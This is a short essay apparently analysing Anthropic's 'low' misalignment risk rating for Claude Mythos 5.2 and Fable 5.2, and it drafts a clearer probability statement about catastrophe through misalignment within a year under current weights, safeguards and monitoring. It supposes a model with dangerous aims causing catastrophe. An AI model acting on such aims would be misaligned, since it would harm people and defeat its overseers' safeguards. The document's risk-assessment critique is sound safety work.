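Anthropic rates the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", but readers must work out which system, period and kind of probability the rating covers. The name alone does not identify the system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to all users.

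A version of the rating that names its probability space might be:

> On the evidence we had on November 9, 2026, we give a probability of at most X that the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 will cause a catastrophe through misalignment within a year. The bound covers every copy that we or our customers run, with the current weights, safeguards and monitoring. X is a degree of belief and includes the chance that our reasoning is wrong.

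The weights are fixed, but the inputs, the sampling, people's responses and any attempts to make the model fail can vary over the year. X also covers Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the model has dangerous aims, even though that is already settled. Test results would go in separate sentences, each with its own scenarios, settings and number of runs.

Anthropic would have to supply X and define catastrophe. If X were 1%, readers could see that it was ten times Clymer and colleagues' example threshold. If the company also stated the largest X it would still call "low", readers would know how much worse the evidence could get before the company stopped using that word.
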